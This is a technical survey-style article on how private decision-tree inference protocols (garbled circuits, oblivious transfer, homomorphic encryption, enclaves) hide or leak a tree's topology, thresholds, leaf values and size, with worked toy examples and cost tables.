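# Whether Private Inference Hides the Structure of Decision Trees

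## Decision trees, private inference and what counts as structure

Private inference is a family of techniques that let a client obtain a prediction from someone else's machine-learning model without showing that person the input. Most of these techniques also aim to hide the model from the client. Decision trees were among the early applications. *SoK* (Kiss, Naderpour and colleagues, 2019), a systematization of the field, dates the first protocol for them to 2007, when the application was remote diagnostic software. A tree is a set of rules that a person can read, which is much of its appeal to doctors who use trees for diagnosis and lenders who use them to assess credit risk. But anyone else who obtains the tree can read the rules too. How well private inference prevents this depends on the part of the tree and on who is trying to learn it.

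### How a tree predicts

The input to a tree is a list of numbers called features, x = (x1, ..., xn). Every internal node, or decision node, compares one feature with a threshold, and every leaf holds an output value. Prediction starts at the top node, the root, and takes the yes or no branch at each test until it arrives at a leaf, whose value is the answer T(x). The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path. A toy tree with two decision nodes and three leaves looks like this:

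```
x1 < 50 ?
  yes: x2 < 20 ?
         yes: leaf A
         no:  leaf B
  no:  leaf C
```

The input (30, 25) passes the first test, fails the second and ends in leaf B. The input (70, 25) fails the first test and ends in leaf C, so the program never reads x2. Trees in use are larger. Kiss and colleagues trained trees on public datasets. Their tree for the iris flower data had 8 decision nodes, and their tree for Boston house prices had 425 and a depth of 30.

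The leaves of a classification tree hold class labels, and those of a regression tree hold numbers. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) points out that several leaves may share a label but the numbers are typically distinct, so an attacker who sees a regression tree's output can usually tell which leaf produced it.

A single tree is usually too weak a predictor, so practitioners combine many. Scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a guide to a widely used Python library, explains that each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement, and that each split may consider only a random subset of the features. The forest averages the trees' predictions. Gradient-boosted trees grow one after another, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and the model adds up one leaf score from every tree: prediction = f1(x) + f2(x) + ... + fK(x).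 XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the documentation of a popular boosting library, explains that forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model trained differently, so one prediction program can serve both. Similarly, a private inference scheme that evaluates single trees and privately adds their results can handle either kind.

### The parts of the structure

Kiss and colleagues specify a tree by its topology, the feature assigned to each decision node, the thresholds and the leaf values. Attackers care about two further properties, which follow from these or from the ensemble as a whole.

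| Part | In the toy tree |
|---|---|
| Topology: which node is the child of which | A second decision node on the root's yes side, a leaf on its no side |
| Feature assignment | x1 at the root, x2 at the second node |
| Thresholds | 50 and 20 |
| Leaf values | A, B and C |
| Repeated use of a feature on one path | None |
| Number of trees | One |

The split structure consists of the topology, feature assignment and thresholds. Leaf values are somewhat different, because the answer a client receives from a single tree is a leaf value.

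Decision trees with different structures can compute the same function. For example, a second tree could test x2 < 20 at the root and then x1 < 50 on both sides, with leaves A and C on the yes side of the root and B and C on the no side. This tree has three decision nodes where the toy tree has two, but it gives the same answer to every input. Someone who sees only answers cannot tell which tree the server holds. A stolen copy can therefore have perfect fidelity, meaning that it agrees with the original on every input, and still have the wrong topology.

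Repeated use of a feature is easy to miss for a similar reason. Suppose the toy tree had a further test, x1 < 30, in place of leaf A. An input that passes both tests on x1 satisfies x1 < 30, so the earlier bound of 50 does not affect the region that the new leaf covers. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier extraction attacks for recovering such boundaries but overlooking the repetition. In their view, repetition shows that a feature was still predictive after earlier splits had used it, and gives some indication of how the training data were distributed. A feature's position is also informative, since scikit-learn treats features near the root as more important because they affect a larger fraction of the inputs.

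Someone who knows only the number of trees can still learn something about the model. In scikit-learn's standard boosting classifier for three or more classes, each training round adds one tree per class, so the total is the number of classes times the number of rounds.

### Why an owner wants the structure hidden

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, give three motives for stealing a model, and each is a reason for its owner to hide it. The plainest is financial. Some prediction services let model owners charge by the query (Google's minimum price at the time was $0.50 per 1,000), and a customer who can copy the model no longer needs to pay. Wu, Feng and colleagues, in *Privately Evaluating Decision Trees and Random Forests*, add that a company's recommendation model is often part of its "secret sauce". But a thief with a commercial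 motive needs only the function the model computes, and the three-node tree described above would sell as well as the toy tree. The commercial motive is therefore a stronger reason to hide thresholds and leaf values than to hide topology.

The second motive is evasion. A person who knows the thresholds of a tree that detects spam, malware or fraud knows how far an input has to move to change the prediction. With the toy tree, someone at (48, 10) gets answer A and needs to raise x1 by only 2 to get C. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, automated this search for whole ensembles. Their method uses an optimization solver to find the nearest input with a different prediction, and on a digit-recognition task they found both forests and boosted trees extremely susceptible. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains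 that the search works because an ensemble can be written as a set of linear inequalities, with constraints that encode the structure of the trees. The problem is NP-hard, so solvers sometimes run out of time on large ensembles. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that exact analysis is far more practical for shallow trees and small ensembles.

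The third motive concerns the people in the training data. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) used a constraint solver to reconstruct a forest's training set from its trees and the number of training examples of each class at every node. Scikit-learn stores these counts by default. The reconstruction was almost error-free when each tree had learned from the full data, and it recovered most of the set when the trees had learned from random samples. But prediction does not require the counts, at least at the internal nodes, so a private protocol has no reason to carry them. An attacker who obtains only the split structure has less information than this attack used.

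*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed between 73% and 96% of a stroke-prediction dataset from boosted trees, but a similar reservation applies. The setting was federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without pooling their data, and the attacker was a participant who could also exploit gradient statistics from training. The structure alone supports a weaker inference. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) describes earlier work that derives a probabilistic dataset from a single tree. This dataset encodes every training set consistent with the tree's structure, so it narrows the possibilities without identifying one.

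An owner could instead try to make the tree safe to reveal by adding calibrated noise during training (differential privacy). Vidal and Ferry report that this noise makes reconstruction less successful but stops the leak entirely only when the model is nearly useless for prediction. Owners of trees trained on medical records therefore still have a reason to hide the structure itself.

### Three deployments

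In the classic arrangement, called private decision tree evaluation (PDTE), the server holds the tree in the clear and the client sends its input in protected form. The client learns the prediction and little else about the tree, and the server learns nothing about the input. Since the server already knows the tree, the tree needs protecting from the client. An outsider who can observe or disturb the server's machine is another possible adversary, of a rather different kind.

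An owner who prefers not to run a service may give the tree to outside servers, either encrypted or split into shares. The servers might then learn the structure from the data they store or from the way they process it. If secrecy depends on splitting the tree between non-colluding servers, two operators who combine their shares can reconstruct it. The client also remains a possible attacker.

In the third deployment, the tree runs unencrypted inside an enclave, a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer. The obvious attacker is the cloud operator. *TrEEStealer* (Sander, Rabich and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) and can also send the model ordinary queries. This is the standard assumption for enclaves, which are designed to let people use a host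 they don't trust.

### The tools

Additively homomorphic encryption lets anyone with the public key turn encryptions of a and b into an encryption of a + b, or multiply an encrypted number by a known constant, without decrypting anything. It doesn't let them multiply two encrypted numbers, so a protocol that compares an encrypted x1 with a threshold typically needs help from the holder of the decryption key.

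Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers, and so in principle any computation. A server can use it to evaluate a whole tree on an encrypted input and send back an encrypted answer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Privacy-Preserving Decision Trees Based on Homomorphic Encryption* (Dia, Arabi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the many protocols that use homomorphic encryption to train decision trees or make predictions with them.

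Oblivious transfer is a protocol between a sender with two messages and a receiver with a choice bit. The receiver obtains the chosen message and learns nothing about the other, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. Versions with more than two messages work the same way, so a client can fetch one leaf value out of many.

A garbled circuit lets two parties compute a function of their private inputs. One party, the garbler, writes the function as a circuit of logic gates, picks two random keys for every wire (one standing for 0 and one for 1) and encrypts each gate under those keys. The other party obtains the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer and evaluates the circuit gate by gate, holding one key per wire without knowing which bit the key stands for.

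Secret sharing splits a value into pieces that each look random on their own. For example, to share the threshold 50 modulo 100, one server could receive 83 and the other 67. These add up to 150, which is 50 modulo 100, but either number alone is consistent with any threshold. Parties can compute on such shares and combine them only at the end.

Enclaves, more generally called trusted execution environments (TEEs), rely on hardware, whereas the other tools rely on mathematics. Intel SGX isolates single processes, and AMD SEV isolates entire virtual machines. Both keep memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside the processor. Remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware, lets a distant user check which code the enclave is running.

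### What a security proof covers

Cryptographers state the goal of a protocol by describing an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party who does the job perfectly. The one that Kiss and colleagues give for PDTE is short:

1. The server privately submits a tree T, consisting of its topology, feature assignment, thresholds and leaf values.
2. The client privately submits an input x.
3. The trusted party computes v = T(x).
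4. The client receives v.

The server receives nothing from the trusted party. A real protocol has no trusted party, so a proof has to show that the protocol is as secure as if it had one. Wu and colleagues give the usual definition, which requires that for every efficient attacker against the real protocol there is an efficient simulator, an algorithm that deals only with the trusted party, such that no efficient observer can tell the two situations apart except with negligible probability. The observer chooses both parties' inputs and sees the final outputs.

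Suppose a client submits (30, 25) to the toy tree and receives B. The simulator is given only the client's input, the answer B and the public facts about the tree, and it must forge every message the client would have received from a real server. If the real messages revealed the threshold 20, a simulator without that threshold could not forge them convincingly. So if the forgery succeeds for every tree and every input, the client learns nothing from the messages about the split structure beyond what the answer and the public facts reveal.

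The security guarantee depends on which attackers the proof covers. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, whereas a malicious party may also deviate from the protocol, for example by sending malformed ciphertexts. The protocols that Kiss and colleagues compare are secure against semi-honest parties, although the one built entirely from garbling techniques can be extended to malicious clients with little overhead. Wu and colleagues also prove a version secure against malicious parties, in which a malicious server cannot learn the client's input but can make the client receive a wrong answer. They regard this as about the best guarantee possible, since the server chooses the tree anyway.

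The guarantee does not cover the answer itself, because the ideal functionality gives it to the client. A client who queries the toy tree with (49, 30) gets B, and with (50, 30) gets C. If x1 takes only whole-number values, those two answers reveal a threshold at exactly 50 without contradicting any security proof. Kiss and colleagues explicitly place extraction by repeated queries out of scope.

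Size is a less obvious exception. The four steps above do not mention it, yet Kiss and colleagues allow the client to learn the size of the tree, and every protocol they compare reveals some measure of it. Wu and colleagues are more explicit about what they make public: the number of features, the number of bits per feature, a bound on the depth and, in the semi-honest protocol, the number of genuine decision nodes. The list of facts a scheme admits to revealing is called its leakage profile. How much the profile reveals depends on the tree. Two decision nodes can form only two shapes, mirror images of each other, so for the toy tree the node count comes close to revealing the topology. Eight nodes, as in the iris tree, allow 1,430 shapes, and several hundred nodes allow far too many to enumerate. Padding the tree with dummy nodes can obscure the count, but it adds computation.

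The guarantee also does not cover leaks through the hardware, because the attacker in these definitions sees only inputs, random choices and messages, not timing, cache activity or power use. A straightforward program for the toy tree performs one test before it returns C and two before it returns A or B, so someone who can measure that difference learns about the path without reading any messages. The definitions also leave out deliberate faults in the chip. An enclave that runs an ordinary tree library has no proof of this kind, and the secrecy of its tree depends on the processor's isolation and on whether the code inside behaves the same way for every input.

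## How two-party protocols hide the tree, and what they still reveal

Two-party protocols, unlike an ordinary tree library in an enclave, come with simulation proofs. Such a proof works only if the messages the client receives look alike whatever the tree. Kiss and colleagues divide these protocols into three phases: feature selection, comparison and path evaluation. Each phase hides a different part of the structure, and a designer can usually change the method for one phase without changing the other two.

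### Selection, comparison and path evaluation

Feature selection hides the feature assignment. In the toy tree, the server must bring x1 to the root and x2 to the second node without seeing either value and without showing the client which feature goes where. In the version based on homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts all its features and sends them to the server. The server picks the ciphertext it needs for each node, adds a random number to the encrypted value and returns the result. The client decrypts two numbers that look random. Without the added numbers, it would find 30 and 25, recognize its own inputs and know which feature each node tests. The alternative is a garbled circuit built as a network of switches, which the server sets so that each feature comes out at the right nodes. This takes more communication, but the server can send most of the data before the client has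 an input.

Comparison hides the thresholds. It must also hide the outcome of each test, because a client who knows that its 30 passed a test on x1 knows that the threshold is above 30. Several of the protocols below use a method that works on the binary digits of the feature x and the threshold y. For each digit position i, the server computes, under encryption,

z_i = x_i − y_i + 1 + 3 × (number of earlier positions where x and y differ).

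One of these values is zero exactly when x < y. For x = 5 (binary 101) and y = 6 (binary 110), the values are 1, 0 and 5. With x and y exchanged, they are 1, 2 and 3. The server multiplies each value by a fresh random number, which leaves a zero unchanged and makes any other value random. It then sends the ciphertexts in random order.

The order must be random because a client with x = 101 that knew a zero came from the second position would learn that y begins with 11. Finally, the server tosses a coin to decide whether to test for x > y instead. The client sees whether there is a zero but does not know which comparison the server tested, so its bit and the server's coin are two shares of the outcome.

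Path evaluation turns these shared outcomes into an answer while hiding the tree's topology and the value of every leaf except the one the input reaches. The protocols differ most in this phase.

### Random flips in a complete tree

Wu and colleagues give every tree of depth d the same shape, a complete tree with 2^d − 1 decision nodes and 2^d leaves. Dummy nodes fill the gaps. A dummy's test always has the same result, and all the leaves below it hold the same value. The toy tree needs one dummy:

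```
node 1: x1 < 50 ?
  left,  node 2: x2 < 20 ?   leaf A | leaf B
  right, node 3: dummy       leaf C | leaf C
```

At each node, 0 means "yes, go left" and 1 means "no, go right", and the dummy always gives 0. The input (30, 25) produces the string 0, 1, 0 for nodes 1, 2 and 3. Its path goes left and then right, to the second leaf, B. The client could fetch that leaf by oblivious transfer, but it would also learn where in the tree its input ended up, and over many queries it could map the tree.

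So the server first tosses a coin for every node, including dummies. If the coin lands heads, the server swaps the node's two subtrees and reverses the node's test. Suppose nodes 1 and 3 get heads. The dummy moves to the left, node 2 moves to the right, and the leaves from left to right are now C, C, A, B. The client receives the string 1, 1, 1, goes right twice and fetches the fourth leaf, which is B again.

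For any given input, each of the eight results of three coin tosses gives a different string. The client therefore sees three random bits regardless of the tree, and a simulator can generate them by tossing its own coins. Wu and colleagues prove the same for trees of any depth when the client is semi-honest.

The proof requires fresh coins for every query. Suppose the server reused the old coins to save work, and the client asked about (70, 25). The outcomes are now 1, 1, 0, and after the same flips the client receives 0, 1, 1. Changing only x1 changed only the first bit, so the root must test x1. If x1 takes whole-number values, the client can then determine that the threshold is 50 with six more queries, setting x1 to 50, 40, 45, 47, 48 and 49.

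Varying x2 would expose the threshold of 20 in the same way, even for inputs that end in leaf C, because the string covers every node. The second bit would never change, which would reveal the dummy node and therefore the tree's topology. Finding a 16-bit threshold takes at most 16 queries. The client would not have to break the protocol's rules, since it only chooses its own inputs. Fresh randomness makes the strings from different queries unrelated, but the client can still compare the answers.

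The complete tree requires much more communication when the real one is deep and sparse. Wu and colleagues' tree for spam detection had only 58 decision nodes but a depth of 17, so the string had 131,071 positions and the client had to download about 17 MB. To limit this overhead, their semi-honest protocol runs the comparison step only for genuine nodes, which reveals how many there are. Their version for malicious clients treats dummies like any other node and keeps the number secret. For a house-price tree with 92 decision nodes, this version raised total communication from 1.9 MB to 256 MB, partly because of the added protection against cheating.

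### Path costs

A later method, which Kiss and colleagues adopt as one of their two options for path evaluation, needs no dummy nodes. After the comparisons, the client encrypts its shares of the outcomes, and the server removes its own random bits from them without decrypting them. The server then has an encrypted bit b for each node, again 0 for yes and 1 for no. It assigns the value b to the yes branch and 1 − b to the no branch, so the branch that the input takes gets 0 and the other gets 1. Each leaf gets the sum of the values along its path.

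| Leaf | Cost | Input (30, 25) | Input (70, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | b1 + b2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | b1 + (1 − b2) | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 − b1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the leaf that the input reaches has cost zero. Computing the costs takes nothing but additions, so additively homomorphic encryption is enough.

For each leaf, the server picks two random numbers r and r′ and sends encryptions of r × cost and r′ × cost + value. These decrypt to 0 and the leaf's value at the leaf with cost zero, and to random values at every other leaf. The server also shuffles the leaves, because otherwise the client would learn from the position of the zero which leaf it had reached.

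Without blinding, a cost of 2 would show that some leaf lies at least two tests deep. The blinding needs two random numbers, r and r′, because if they were equal, the client could subtract one decrypted number from the other and read the value of every leaf.

A leaf just below the root produces the same kind of pair as one 30 levels down, so the client learns nothing about path lengths. The client does learn the number of decision nodes, because it takes part in one comparison for each.

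### What padding costs

The other option Kiss and colleagues consider is a garbled tree. The client receives all the nodes encrypted, and at each node it holds the key to only one of the two children, so it follows a single path without knowing what any node tests. But it can count its steps, and the counts from repeated queries would gradually reveal the topology. The first protocol, from 2007, revealed the path length this way.

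Kiss and colleagues therefore extend every short path to the full depth. Their dummy nodes have a single exit, so each adds one node and not a whole subtree. They call this depth-padding, and it is far cheaper than completing the tree:

| Tree | Depth | Decision nodes | After depth-padding | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 8 | 19 | 31 |
| Breast cancer | 7 | 21 | 66 | 127 |
| Digits | 15 | 168 | 1,161 | 32,767 |
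| Diabetes | 28 | 393 | 6,432 | about 268 million |
| Boston house prices | 30 | 425 | 6,768 | about 1.07 billion |

Depth-padding makes the diabetes tree 16 times larger, while padding it to a complete tree would make it nearly 700,000 times larger. A tree with m decision nodes has at most m(m + 1)/2 decision nodes after depth-padding.

The client learns the padded size and the depth. Kiss and colleagues avoid revealing the original size as well, because a client could learn more from both sizes than from either alone. The difference between the two sizes is the total number of levels by which the leaves fall short of the full depth. For the iris tree this difference is 11, from which a client could work out that the nine leaves lie at an average depth of about 3.8.

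### One node per level

Wu and colleagues' method and the path-cost method both compare at every genuine node. An ordinary program makes only one comparison per level, and private protocols can do the same if neither party can tell which node they are visiting. *Private Evaluation of Decision Trees using Sublinear Cost* (Tueno, Kerschbaum and Katzenbeisser, 2019) stores the tree as an array. Each entry holds a threshold, a feature number and the positions of the two children. The server knows a random number r, and the client knows the current position plus r. To read an entry, the server rotates the array by r places and masks all the entries with one random value. The client then uses oblivious transfer to fetch the entry at the shifted position it knows. It gets a masked node it cannot read, and the server does not learn which one it took. A small garbled circuit performs the comparison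 and gives each party a share of the next position.

This takes d comparisons and 4d rounds of communication for a tree of depth d. For very large trees, Tueno and colleagues replace the rotation with oblivious RAM, a data structure that hides which memory cells a program reads. The amount of communication then depends on the tree's depth instead of its size, but the number of rounds rises to d² + 3d. A tree of depth 28 needs 868 rounds instead of 112.

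Stopping early would leak information to both parties. If the toy tree's evaluation ended after one comparison, the server would know that the client had received C and therefore that x1 was at least 50. The client would know that the tree has a leaf directly below the root. Tueno and colleagues avoid this by assuming a complete tree. They also suggest a more efficient variant for sparse trees that searches only the nodes present at each level. Ma, Tai and colleagues, in *Let’s Stride Blindfolded in a Forest*, object that this variant leaks the tree's structure by revealing the number of nodes at each level.

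Ma and colleagues pad sparse trees with at most one dummy node per level, shared by all the short paths. The client receives the whole encrypted tree in advance. At each level, the comparison gives the client one of two keys, which decrypts one child of the current node. A path that reaches its leaf early continues through the dummies. Every node carries a share of a value that is zero everywhere except at the leaf, and the client adds up the shares along the path. This prevents the client from learning where the real path ended. The diabetes tree needs a little over 800 entries in this scheme, including leaves.

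Bai, Song and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scalable Private Decision Tree Evaluation with Sublinear Communication* that the scheme supports only one classification per encrypted tree, and that it is unclear how to support more without sending a newly permuted tree each time. Reusing a tree could expose its structure, because the same two keys serve all the nodes on a level. A client whose second query took the opposite branch at every level would hold both keys for each level, so it could open every node and follow the pointers between them to learn the topology. The thresholds would still be masked, but those on the same level share one mask, so the client could subtract one from another to learn how far apart they are.

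Bai and colleagues need only one setup for many queries. They make every leaf point back to itself, so that the toy tree becomes this array:

```
0: x1 < 50 ?   yes -> 1, no -> 4
1: x2 < 20 ?   yes -> 2, no -> 3
2: leaf A      -> 2
3: leaf B      -> 3
4: leaf C      -> 4
```

The input (70, 25) visits positions 0, 4 and 4, and its result after two steps is C. A path that reaches its leaf early stays there, so every input takes the same number of steps without any padding of the tree, and the server can hide the depth by running more steps than the tree needs. The client keeps an encrypted copy of the array, which can be reused because the client never learns which entry the two parties are reading and never holds a key that decrypts one. The client does learn the number of nodes. The version built on homomorphic encryption takes 8d rounds, which is a lot on a slow connection.

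### Forests

If a server evaluates a forest by running a single-tree protocol once per tree, the client sees each tree's output. Wu and colleagues prevent this when the forest's prediction is a sum or an average. The server adds a random number to all the leaves of a tree, using a different number for each tree, and separately sends the total of these random numbers. If three trees output 4, 7 and 1, the client receives three numbers that look random, adds them, subtracts the total the server sent and gets 12. The client still learns how many trees there are, how many comparisons they contain in all and how deep they are, or at least a bound on the depth. The method does not extend to a majority vote among many classes, because such a vote is not a sum.

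In *Secure Decision Forest Evaluation*, Bettaieb, Bidoux and colleagues (2021) have the server receive the result, rather than the client as is usual. Their application is continuous authentication, in which a server checks from typing and swiping patterns that the same person is still using a device. The server also learns how many trees voted to accept. This number leaks information about the client's input rather than about the model, and Bettaieb and colleagues consider it a feature because the server can use it as a confidence score.

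These protocols aim to hide less of the model than the others do. They treat the forest's global structure as public and the thresholds as secret. The client may also learn which features the trees use, unless the server adds dummy comparisons. Dummy comparisons add no overhead during the query, because the client's message at that stage depends on the number of paths, not their length.

### Kangaroo: publishing a disguised shape

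Trees in real decision forests can have hundreds of nodes each, and most protocols do more work for every node or every level. *Kangaroo* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by packing many nodes into one ciphertext, which holds 8,192 numbers in separate slots and lets the server operate on all of them at once. The client sends its feature list, repeated once per node. The server multiplies each copy by a row of zeros with a single 1, which keeps only the feature that the node tests, and then moves the result to a fixed slot. Nodes from many trees fill the remaining slots.

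Unusually, the server publishes a disguised version of the tree's shape and uses it for every query. To disguise the shape, the server adds dummy nodes and tosses a coin at each node to decide whether to swap its children. Reusing a published shape would make the protocol of Wu and colleagues insecure, because its client sees the outcome at each node. Here, the server masks the outcomes with fresh random numbers before the client adds them up along the published paths.

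The swaps hide little of the topology, however. The 1,430 shapes with eight decision nodes fall into only 46 groups if left and right do not matter, and a client who saw the swapped tree without any dummies would know which group it belongs to. How well the topology is hidden therefore depends on how many dummies the server adds and where. The server also publishes a minimum and a maximum for each feature. Xu and colleagues advise widening the published range where the true one is sensitive.

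The comparison step may also reveal how far a feature lies from its threshold. The server sends the client a × (x − y) + b, with a random sign, where a and b are random numbers and a stays below a fixed limit. A large result can therefore come only from a large difference between feature and threshold. Since each node keeps its slot from query to query, a client could send the same input many times and average the sizes of each node's results to estimate that difference. This is an inference from the published formula, not a demonstrated attack, but Xu and colleagues list these differences among the data to protect.

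Packing also makes shuffling harder. With path costs, the server must put the leaves in random order, but the rearrangement that takes little compute on a packed ciphertext is rotation, which moves every slot by the same distance. Rotation can produce only nine of the 362,880 possible orders of nine leaves, and anyone who can identify one leaf afterwards can identify them all. Xu and colleagues warn that shuffling by a single rotation might reveal the comparison results of individual paths. Their own protocol avoids the shuffle by converting the costs into a 1 for the correct leaf and a 0 for all others, then multiplying these by the leaf values while everything is still encrypted.

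In their largest test, Xu and colleagues evaluated a forest of 969 trees with 411,825 nodes, or 425 per tree, over a simulated long-distance connection. The evaluation took about 60 milliseconds per tree, or roughly a minute for the whole forest.

### What a known size gives away

The protocols reveal different combinations of facts. In the table, d is the depth, and the client learns each fact unless otherwise noted.

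| Protocol | Number of nodes | Depth | Rounds | Also revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled tree of 2007 | Yes | Not directly | 4 | Length of the path taken |
| Wu and colleagues, semi-honest | Genuine decision nodes | Upper bound | 6 | Bits per feature |
| Wu and colleagues, malicious clients | No | Upper bound | 2 | Bits per feature |
| Path costs | Yes | No | 4 | |
| Garbled tree with depth-padding | Padded number only | Yes | 2 to 4 | |
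| Tueno and colleagues | No | Yes | 4d, or d² + 3d | |
| Ma and colleagues, sparse trees | Upper bound | Upper bound | 2d − 1 | Bits per feature |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes, unless extra steps hide it | 8d | |
| Xu and colleagues | Padded number only | Of the padded tree | 4 round trips | Disguised shape, feature ranges |
| Bettaieb and colleagues | Number of accepting paths | Longest path | 1 message per query | To the server: number of accepting trees |

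The number of features is public in all of these protocols, because the client has to know what to submit, but it can include features that the tree never tests. Summaries of what these protocols leak are not always reliable. The semi-honest protocol of Wu and colleagues reveals both the number of nodes and the depth, but Kiss and colleagues list only the number of nodes, and Ma and colleagues list only the depth.

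It is possible to estimate how much these facts are worth to an attacker. A tree is either a single leaf or a root with two subtrees, so the number of shapes with depth at most h + 1 is 1 plus the square of the number with depth at most h. Starting from a single leaf, this gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. For a tree the size of the iris tree, the possibilities shrink as follows:

| What the client knows | Possible shapes | Bits still hidden |
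|---|---|---|
| Depth at most 5 | 458,330 | 18.8 |
| Eight decision nodes | 1,430 | 10.5 |
| Eight decision nodes and depth exactly 5 | 376 | 8.6 |
| Nodes on each level, for example 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 144 | 7.2 |

If the server reveals the node count and the tree's exact depth, rather than only a bound on the depth, it leaks about 10 of the 19 bits of information in the topology.

The rest of the split structure takes many more bits to describe. Choosing one of three features at each of eight nodes adds another 12.7 bits, and eight 16-bit thresholds add 128. A client who knows only that there are eight decision nodes is missing about 151 bits, most of them in the thresholds.

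These figures are upper limits because they treat every tree as equally likely. Training favors some features and thresholds over others, so an attacker with similar data could guess better than chance. Knowing the node count helps an attacker less as trees grow. The digits tree has 168 decision nodes, and even when that count is known, specifying its shape alone takes about 324 bits.

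## Homomorphic encryption: what the encrypted reply carries

In most two-party protocols, the client takes part in every comparison and can count them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the server evaluate the tree alone. The client sends one encrypted input, may go offline, and later decrypts one reply. *Non-Interactive Private Decision Tree Evaluation* (Tueno, Boev and Kerschbaum, 2019) presents an early protocol of this kind. The client receives far fewer messages to study, but the server computes the reply from the secret tree and the client can decrypt it, so the reply could still reveal something about the tree's structure.

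### Evaluating every path at once

The server first computes an encrypted comparison bit b for every decision node, again 0 for yes and 1 for no. The server then assigns 1 − b to the yes branch and b to the no branch, so the branch that the input takes always gets a 1. (Path costs with additive encryption put a 0 there instead, because that method can only add.) Next, the server multiplies the values along the path to each leaf. The product is 1 for the leaf that the input reaches and 0 for every other leaf. Finally, the server multiplies each leaf's value by its product and adds up the results. For the toy tree, the whole computation is

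T(x) = (1 − b1) × (1 − b2) × A + (1 − b1) × b2 × B + b1 × C.

| Leaf | Product | Input (30, 25) | Input (70, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1 − b1) × (1 − b2) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1 − b1) × b2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | b1 | 0 | 1 |

For (30, 25), the sum is 0 × A + 1 × B + 0 × C = B. The bits and products stay encrypted, so the server never learns which leaf supplied the answer.

A server that cannot read b cannot tell which child to visit next. Cong, Kang and colleagues explain in *Faster Private Decision Tree Evaluation for Batched Input from Homomorphic Encryption* that the server therefore has to evaluate both children, unless it uses a resource-intensive private lookup. Evaluating both solves one problem of the two-party protocols, because every input goes through the same operations. There is no path length to hide, and a sparse tree needs no dummy nodes.

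With 16-bit features, Tueno and colleagues needed 3.66 seconds for a tree the same size as Wu and colleagues' spam-detection tree, which had 58 decision nodes and a depth of 17. A house-price tree with 92 nodes took 6.30 seconds, although its depth was only 13. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of nodes, so the waiting time may reveal something about the tree's size.

### What the client can count

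Before decrypting the reply, the client knows the encryption parameters and the number and size of the ciphertexts. The parameters matter because of noise, a small random error that encryption adds to every ciphertext. Additions increase the noise slightly, and multiplications increase it much more. If the noise grows too large, decryption gives a wrong result.

A levelled scheme supports only a limited number of successive multiplications, known as its multiplicative depth, and a higher limit requires larger ciphertexts. In the three settings that Tueno and colleagues tried for the bitwise version of their protocol, one ciphertext took up 1.7, 3.7 or 8.8 MB. The client has to know the limit to generate the keys, and can infer from it a bound on the depth of the tree.

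The bound is loose because the server can multiply the values on a path in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, so a path of 16 tests needs only four levels of multiplication. With 16-bit features, the comparisons take another five levels and the leaf values one more. Every tree with a depth from 9 to 16 therefore needs the same ten levels. To hide even this range, the server could choose parameters for twelve levels, which are enough for any depth up to 64.

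The same protocol runs on TFHE, a scheme without such a limit. TFHE refreshes a ciphertext after every logic gate by bootstrapping, a procedure that reduces the noise to a fixed level. Every tree can therefore use the same parameters, which imply no bound on its depth or size.

The reply can reveal more than the parameters do. In the bitwise version, the server returns the bits of the predicted label, either packed into one ciphertext or in one ciphertext per bit. Tueno and colleagues list no leakage for this version, because the client already knows how many labels are possible. But their security definition gives the client's simulator the depth of the tree, so a proof under that definition does not show that the depth stays hidden.

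Their notation also gives every leaf its own label, numbered from the top of the tree down. A service that returned these labels would reveal the position of the leaf each input reached. If all the leaves share two class labels instead, the answer is a single bit regardless of the tree's structure.

A second version of the protocol works on integers and returns one masked value per leaf, in random order. It openly reveals the number of decision nodes, which is always one less than the number of leaves. One ciphertext holds up to 6,198 values, so a complete tree of depth 12 needs one ciphertext and one of depth 13 needs two. Even when one ciphertext is enough, the client may be able to count the occupied places unless the server fills the empty ones with random values.

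### Comparing with a threshold the server can read

A bitwise comparison needs many encrypted multiplications. In the classic arrangement, however, the server knows its own thresholds, and Cong, Das and colleagues (2022), in *SortingHat*, used this to speed up the comparison. Mahdavi and Linkov (2023), in *Level Up*, set out the method in detail. The client encrypts a feature value a as the polynomial X^a. Multiplication of these polynomials follows the rule X^N = −1, where N is one of the encryption parameters, so any power that reaches N wraps around to the beginning with its sign reversed. To compare a with a threshold y, the server multiplies the encrypted polynomial by

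½ × X^(−y) × (1 + X + X² + ... + X^(N−1))

and adds ½. The constant term of the result is 1 if a is at most y, and 0 otherwise.

For N = 8, a = 6 and y = 3, the coefficients of the product, starting with the constant term, are −½, −½, −½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½. Adding ½ to the constant term gives 0, which is correct because 6 is greater than 3.

But the other coefficients show where the sign changes, which is after the third place because a − y = 3. A client who decrypted the whole polynomial would know a and could work out the threshold from a single query. The version in *Level Up* therefore adds a random polynomial that masks every coefficient except the constant term. An encrypted result can contain more than the number the client is supposed to read, and the designer has to hide the rest.

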